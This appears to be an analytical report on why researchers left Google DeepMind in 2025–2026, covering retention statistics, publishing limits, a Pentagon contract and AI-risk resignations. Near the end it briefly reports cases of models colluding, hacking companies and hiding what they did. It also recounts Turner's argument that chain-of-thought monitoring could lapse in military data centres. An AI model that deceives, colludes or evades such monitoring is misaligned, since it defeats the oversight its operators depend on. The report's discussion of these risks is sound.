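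An employee who receives shares before an initial public offering (IPO) can make a great deal of money if the price then rises. Alphabet has been public since 2004, and its shares are unlikely to multiply in value so quickly. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) described this as a clear advantage for OpenAI and Anthropic.

The frustration was about Gemini. Three engineers said Gemini 3.5 Pro was delayed because Google failed to prioritise coding in the summer of 2025. One of them said Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while its rivals worked on coding and on agents that carry out tasks by themselves. Trying to catch up then wore people out. The same engineer had been working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time" and said that constant crunch leads to burnout.

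Staff also complained that Hassabis was distant, in contrast to Google's cofounder Sergey Brin, who had come out of retirement and was working closely with the Gemini engineers. People in London felt that power was shifting to California. Jumper, Adler and Pritzel were all based in London, but Nolan's sources don't say that this was why they left.

Google disputed much of this. A spokesperson told Nolan that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited California, that power was not shifting there, and that people in the industry change companies all the time. Google admitted it needed to improve in coding and agents, and said its teams were working on it.

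Access to computing power may have mattered too. Axios lists it among the factors top researchers weigh, along with money, a company's chances of leading the field, and whether they trust its leaders to use that power responsibly. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, which ought to give it an advantage. But SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about chips and AI, estimates that more than 20% of the TPUs shipped between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic. Researchers who leave for Anthropic may therefore still use Google's chips. SemiAnalysis criticises Google for committing so much capacity to Gemini's fiercest competitors under long contracts.

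### Was it an exodus?

Kahn wrote in June of talent "streaming out" of Google DeepMind, and SemiAnalysis pointed to many exits from its reinforcement learning teams. Zeki and the venture capital firm SignalFire have published figures that can be used to test such descriptions. SignalFire (2025) took people hired at least two years earlier and calculated how many were still at the company after two years.

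| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire, May 2025) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

Google DeepMind is a close second on one measure and last on the other. The rankings differ partly because SignalFire studied 2023 and 2024, before most of the moves to Microsoft and Meta. Its figure also covers only a person's first two years at a company, so it excludes departures like that of Jumper, who had been at DeepMind for nearly nine years. For Meta, the figure covers the whole company, not just the AI staff.

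Zeki's ratio has a different weakness, because it depends on how fast a company is hiring. If two laboratories with 1,000 staff each lose 100 people in a year, but one hires 1,000 and the other hires 200, their ratios are 10 to 1 and 2 to 1 even though they lose people at the same rate. Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI, against 27% at Google DeepMind. The ratios would therefore differ even if nobody at DeepMind were unhappy. The fall in DeepMind's own ratio, from about 12 to about 2, is more informative, but slower hiring could have caused some of that fall.

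SignalFire's most quoted finding is that engineers were nearly 11 times as likely to go from DeepMind to Anthropic as the other way. SignalFire explained this partly by Anthropic being a fashionable young company and DeepMind having a much larger staff who had been there longer. The ratio doesn't show how many people moved, since 11 against 1 and 110 against 10 would look the same. SignalFire worked from public LinkedIn profiles, which people fill in themselves and don't always keep up to date.

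The 11-to-1 figure was also more than a year old when The Next Web used it in its coverage of Jumper's exit. SignalFire (2026) published a new edition of its report that same month, but it had no updated figure for retention or for moves between DeepMind and Anthropic. Between the two editions, SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) named Google among the companies best at keeping their engineers.

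The better evidence for 2026 is Zeki's finding that a quarter of leavers went to Anthropic. Zeki followed 20,900 people but says its public sources may miss some staff. Nolan's article gives the destinations only as percentages, so it is unclear how many people make up that quarter. Google DeepMind did not respond to her request for comment on the findings.

Zeki's claim of a "net loss" of expertise in language models and multimodal systems (models that handle images or sound as well as text) is misleading. Zeki bases it on the fact that 19.2% of leavers specialised in these areas, compared with 15.6% of joiners. But if two people join for every one who leaves, 100 departures take away about 19 such specialists while 200 arrivals bring about 31. Google DeepMind would then have more of these specialists than before, although they would make up a smaller share of its staff. The newcomers may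 be less experienced.

The AlphaFold group is a clearer case of heavy loss. The AlphaFold2 paper, published in 2021, lists 29 authors. By Zeki's count, 13 of them have left DeepMind in the roughly five years since.

Google DeepMind is still growing, so "exodus" is too strong a word for the laboratory as a whole. It fits better for particular groups of senior people, and the summer of 2026 stood out even among the moves reported in the press. Keenable's *frontier lab talent flows* (2026) lists 51 reported moves between leading laboratories from January 2025 to late August 2026. Only six were from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, but four of those came in June 2026. The most common move was from OpenAI to Meta, with 14.

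### Whom Google hired in return

Google has recruited from its rivals too. When the Financial Times counted the moves to Microsoft in 2025, an unnamed person close to DeepMind, who had an interest in defending it, told the newspaper that the lab had hired a similar number from Microsoft and was losing staff at a below-average rate, according to Verdict. The same month, Google hired Varun Mohan and Douglas Chen, the founders of the AI coding company Windsurf, in a deal reportedly worth $2.4 billion. Like the Character.AI deal, it combined a technology licence with the hiring of key staff. Google was therefore spending heavily on coding talent during the same summer that, according to its own engineers, it was neglecting coding.

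Some of Google's hires were former employees. CNBC reported in December 2025 that they made up about a fifth of the AI software engineers Google hired that year. Keenable lists Barret Zoph, a former Google Brain researcher, as joining Google DeepMind in August 2026, two months after he left OpenAI for the second time. Its list is compiled automatically from press reports, so the move needs better confirmation.

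Zeki found that Google DeepMind was gaining expertise in robotics and in machine learning for science. But its weight in the job market of Europe, the Middle East and Africa has shrunk. In 2022–23 it made 49% of the research and advanced engineering hires that Zeki tracked there, and by 2025–26 only 18.6%. Mistral and Anthropic gained most from the change. Some decline was inevitable once other companies began recruiting in the region, but people who might once have had to leave Europe to work on advanced AI outside DeepMind now have several employers to choose from.

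## Did anyone leave over Google's direction or the risks of AI?

Some people left for these reasons and said so publicly, though they were not the most famous of those who left. Nicholas Carlini objected to limits on publishing, Alex Turner and Sofia Liguori objected to military contracts, and Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels warned about where AI is heading when they left. Among the best-known names, Jeff Dean came closest to criticising Google's direction, and his criticism was mild.

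### Commercial pressure and Discovery Loop

Dean left after 27 years at Google with three colleagues: Quoc Le; Oriol Vinyals, who had helped lead Gemini; and Sanjay Ghemawat, who had worked with Dean for more than two decades. Dean told Wired that the idea for their company had come together only in recent weeks, according to GeekWire. Vinyals wrote on X that the person who had brought him to Google 13 years earlier was now "challenging me to take the next leap", according to The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*.

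The company, Discovery Loop, wants to automate research. Its software would propose an experiment, run it, evaluate the result and use that to choose the next experiment, repeating the cycle thousands of times. Jordan Jacobs of Radical Ventures, one of the lead investors, published excerpts from Dean's announcement. In them, Dean wrote that the company would start with machine learning research, where it would be its own first customer, and that the approach could later help with problems across science and engineering.

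According to Nolan's summary of the interview, Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company lets the team make decisions that aren't purely in the company's financial interest. This fits the founders' choice of a public benefit corporation. But in that summary Dean doesn't name anything that Google stopped him from doing, so the remark better explains why he chose this kind of company than why he left.

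Google's involvement in the venture also suggests that the exit was not a protest. Alphabet invested in the first funding round, which Radical and Khosla Ventures led, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that advised the company. Google will supply computing power for at least the first year. In his message to staff, Pichai said that the two companies would work together on research into machine learning systems, and that Dean wanted "to try something new". Because the start-up gets its computing power from Google, it is not entirely free of Google's commercial interests, and its other investors will also want returns.

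Commentators interpreted the move differently. Cade Metz of the New York Times, quoted in The Week, thought that venture funding and the chance to run his own company had drawn Dean away. Arjun Kharpal of CNBC, also quoted there, saw the wider reshuffle as a turn towards making money from AI and away from long-shot projects. This matches former staff's complaints that Gemini was crowding out open-ended science, but Kharpal was describing Google's plans and had no particular evidence about Dean's motives.

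Discovery Loop plans to use its system first to improve its own AI designs, but Dean doesn't mention the risks of automating AI research in the excerpts that Jacobs published. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) groups the company with other ventures betting on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The company's stated mission is to accelerate discovery, so its legal form lets the directors put discovery ahead of profit but doesn't commit them to caution.

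### Limits on publishing

Carlini, who studies security flaws in AI models, made the most direct complaint about DeepMind's leadership in 2025. *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), published that March, is a shortened version of the document he had sent his colleagues. He had joined Google Brain in 2018, when he thought it was by far the best place to do open research. Since Brain's merger with DeepMind, he wrote, he no longer believed that DeepMind and its leaders supported the kind of security and privacy research he liked to do. He said he had no complaint about his colleagues or immediate managers.

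He believes that research into security and flaws in machine learning should be open by default, because the field has much to learn in limited time and no single organisation can work it all out. He also believes that scientific papers should be written for scientists, without the puffery of a press release or the hedging of a legal document. DeepMind's leaders did not share these beliefs, he wrote, so getting a paper approved had become much harder than when he joined. Outsiders could not tell because he had kept publishing, but he had done so only by forcing his papers through regardless of the rules.

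Carlini also explained why he was joining another large AI company. He accepts that a company may keep its methods for training models and designing products to itself, but he thinks safety shouldn't give one company an advantage over another, because everyone needs it and nobody yet knows how to achieve it. He had spent more than twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic, from the co-founders to junior researchers, and concluded that they agreed with him about what a company should and shouldn't keep to itself. He had also considered starting a security nonprofit or going to a university, but thought he could do more good where he could influence powerful models before their release.

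He hedged this endorsement by committing to only one year, saying that nobody should ever trust a company completely, and admitting that he had received assurances another recruit might not get. He kept the details of his disputes with DeepMind private, so it is hard to judge whether the company was suppressing important findings or mostly insisting on cautious wording. Companies have some legitimate reasons to review security papers, since describing an unfixed flaw can help attackers.

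Current and former staff described similar restrictions to the Financial Times, which reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had added more layers of review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Google replied that it remained committed to publishing research. The embargo seems meant mainly to keep useful ideas from competitors. That purpose differs from the control over security research that bothered Carlini, but both would make it harder to publish.

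### Military work

The military dispute goes back to DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014. Turner (2026) recounts in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Google bought the company on a promise that its AI would never be used for military or weapons purposes. In 2018, Google staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google then published principles ruling out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. That year, DeepMind, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Dean also signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding to fire.

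By 2024 some staff thought Google was drifting from those commitments. In August, Time magazine reported that nearly 200 people at DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, had signed a letter asking it to end its work with military organisations. In February 2025 Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change. According to Turner, Hassabis later told staff that the principles had not changed, and defended working with governments as a way to help democratic values prevail. Google's test was apparently whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms. Turner answered that a principle is a commitment made in advance, so that a company can't talk itself out of it later.

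On 27 April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work. The agreement covers "any lawful government purpose", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Two months earlier, Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had responded by designating it a supply-chain risk.

Google told reporters that it had amended an existing contract to give the Pentagon API access, which lets other software send requests to a model, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A spokesperson also said both sides agreed that the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, according to Ground News' *A Google Researcher Says He's 'Ashamed'*. Turner considers neither point a real safeguard. He says the wording isn't binding, and he suspects that the models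 run on servers inside the military's isolated network, where Google can't see the requests.

**Turner's campaign and resignation.** Turner, a safety researcher, had tried for months to prevent the deal. He began in January by objecting to Google's sale of cloud services to US immigration agencies, and widened his campaign when the Pentagon started pressing AI companies for unrestricted terms. He thought Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might listen to about ten people it would struggle to replace, or even to Dean alone. He also thought management could break up a larger group more easily, by offering a few members big retention bonuses and leaving the others unsure who was still committed.

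About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to act. Dean did sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, along with other Google and OpenAI researchers. The New York Times reported that those signatures made some officials more wary of relying on Google. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and an internal review body. AI staff would get a yearly report showing when executives had overruled that body. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Turner says they never gave him an assessment, and Google signed the contract.

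Turner then resigned with no job to go to, and declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team. This makes his stated reason more believable than one from someone moving to a better-paid post. However, he says he had been thinking about leaving since February, partly because he might do better safety work elsewhere, and would probably have stayed a few more months without the deal. The deal may therefore have affected the timing of his departure more than his decision to leave. His account of the campaign is also one-sided, since the executives he criticises haven't given theirs in the same detail. He does credit Google with one decision, to stop bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review.

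**Others who resigned.** When Turner published his essay, he knew of only one other person who had left over the agreement, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security who worked outside DeepMind. Mayrhofer wrote that "management has lost its moral compass". By August, several employees had publicly said they resigned over the agreement, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

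Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, resigned in October. She had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently through power grids, and became uneasy when she learned about Project Nimbus, Google's contract to supply cloud and AI services to Israel. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she stopped work the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. Her resignation letter urged colleagues to "stay human". By then, her objections went beyond weapons. She wrote that she no longer expected DeepMind's technology to do more good than harm, and that racing to deploy AI agents in the current political climate was a terrible idea.

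Many more people objected without leaving. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, wrote on X that he felt "incredibly ashamed" of his position there, but he was still at the company when Turner published his essay. More than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work, and a staff protest letter had about a thousand signatures by early May, according to a researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2026). DeepMind workers in Britain also began campaigning for union recognition. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) described the campaign as a bid to form the first union at a leading AI laboratory.

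Employees had less influence than in 2018. One person told Fortune that Google had learned from the Maven protests and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. The dispute still affected morale. The current and former staff who told Nolan in August about delayed models and prominent exits also described a bruising internal fight over defence contracts.

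The Pentagon deal can't be ruled out as a factor in Dean's exit, but there is little reason to treat it as the main one. Turner had argued that the 2018 pledge obliged Dean to leave once Google signed the deal. When Dean left, Turner added a note to his essay praising him for honouring the pledge, but acknowledged that no public information tied the exit to the Pentagon. Some circumstantial evidence supports a connection. Dean had repeated his pledge publicly that year, and Metz described him as one of the few Silicon Valley executives to speak out against the government's immigration agenda. But he stayed for more than three months after the deal, gave another reason for leaving, and took money from Google for his new company.

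### AI risk

Chughtai and Engels, both researchers on DeepMind's AGI safety team, announced their exits on X in September 2026. Chughtai wrote that he was extremely concerned about the course AI was on by default, and that humanity might be running out of time to avoid catastrophe. *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Chughtai thinks AI systems are becoming more capable faster than researchers are learning to reliably align them with what people want. He asked AI companies to slow their race, be more open and coordinate on a pace that society can absorb. He said his next job would be to help more people work on reducing catastrophic risk.

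Engels had left about three weeks earlier for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He had enjoyed his work at DeepMind and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, but thought the stakes were too high to stay. His main worry was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that a safe version could bring enormous benefits, but that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliable enough for it. He cited recent cases of models colluding, hacking into companies and hiding what they had done. He thought none was especially dangerous in itself, but that together they showed current systems weren't ready to build their successors. Dean's new company hopes to automate this kind of research.

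Both men were warning about the whole industry, so their posts aren't good evidence that DeepMind was more reckless than its competitors. They chose jobs where they thought they could reduce the danger. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, had earlier left DeepMind for the British government's AI institute for a similar reason. He writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he saw the move as setting aside technical safety research to advise on policy.

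Turner said he left because of the military deal, but he also connects the deal to the danger of losing control of AI. One of the best ways to catch a deceptive model is to read its chain of thought, the rough working it writes out before it answers. Turner believes any credible safety case for DeepMind's models would rely heavily on this. He argues that in an isolated military data centre, trained people would probably not be reading the chain of thought. A model with harmful goals would then be weakly supervised and have access to powerful decision-makers. He hopes the military will develop the necessary expertise.

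His former colleagues Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who lead safety work at DeepMind, agree with him that being able to read a model's reasoning is valuable. They argued for preserving that ability in an essay for the DeepMind Institute, a platform that researchers at Google and DeepMind started for ideas about AGI. Legg, now DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, introduced the platform with Hassabis and James Manyika. The essays suggest that Legg, Shah and Dragan are all still at DeepMind.

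Shah may have stayed partly because he is relatively optimistic. He told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in December 2025 that he expected researchers to foresee most problems and be able to work on them in advance. Wiblin objected that success in aligning today's models is weak evidence about systems more capable than people. People who stay also don't necessarily think the danger is negligible. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) that the chance of AI causing human extinction is "not zero" and that any more precise figure would be a guess.

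Researchers have also moved into safety work from other teams within DeepMind. Irpan (2024), who had worked on robotics there for eight years, joined its safety team in the summer of 2024, partly because he wanted a change. Two years later, however, Google decided to move its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division. The move raised fears that the team would lose independence and access to the people building the models, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

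### Why the silence of senior leavers proves little

No senior researcher who left DeepMind between 2024 and 2026 is known to have given AI risk as the main reason. By contrast, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, and David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, publicly criticised their employers when they resigned in autumn 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, the best-known Google researcher to leave over the issue, left in 2023 so that he could warn about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google.

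Hinton's explanation suggests one reason not to read much into the others' silence. People who still work with Google have to consider its interests, and several senior leavers do, including Dean and David Silver, who both rely on it for computing power. Others may hold a lot of Alphabet shares and not want to reduce their value, and employment contracts commonly require people to keep a company's internal affairs confidential after they leave. John Jumper and Noam Shazeer had another reason to avoid the subject. If they had said that AI was becoming too dangerous, people would have asked why they were joining Anthropic and OpenAI to build more of it.

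The people who did speak about risk mostly had fewer such ties. Turner had no new employer, and Engels went to a nonprofit. This may be because business interests keep others quiet, or because the people most worried about AI avoid jobs at companies that build it. Even those who spoke out held some things back. Carlini kept the specifics of his complaints private, and Turner won't say what Dean told him over lunch in March, six weeks before Google signed.
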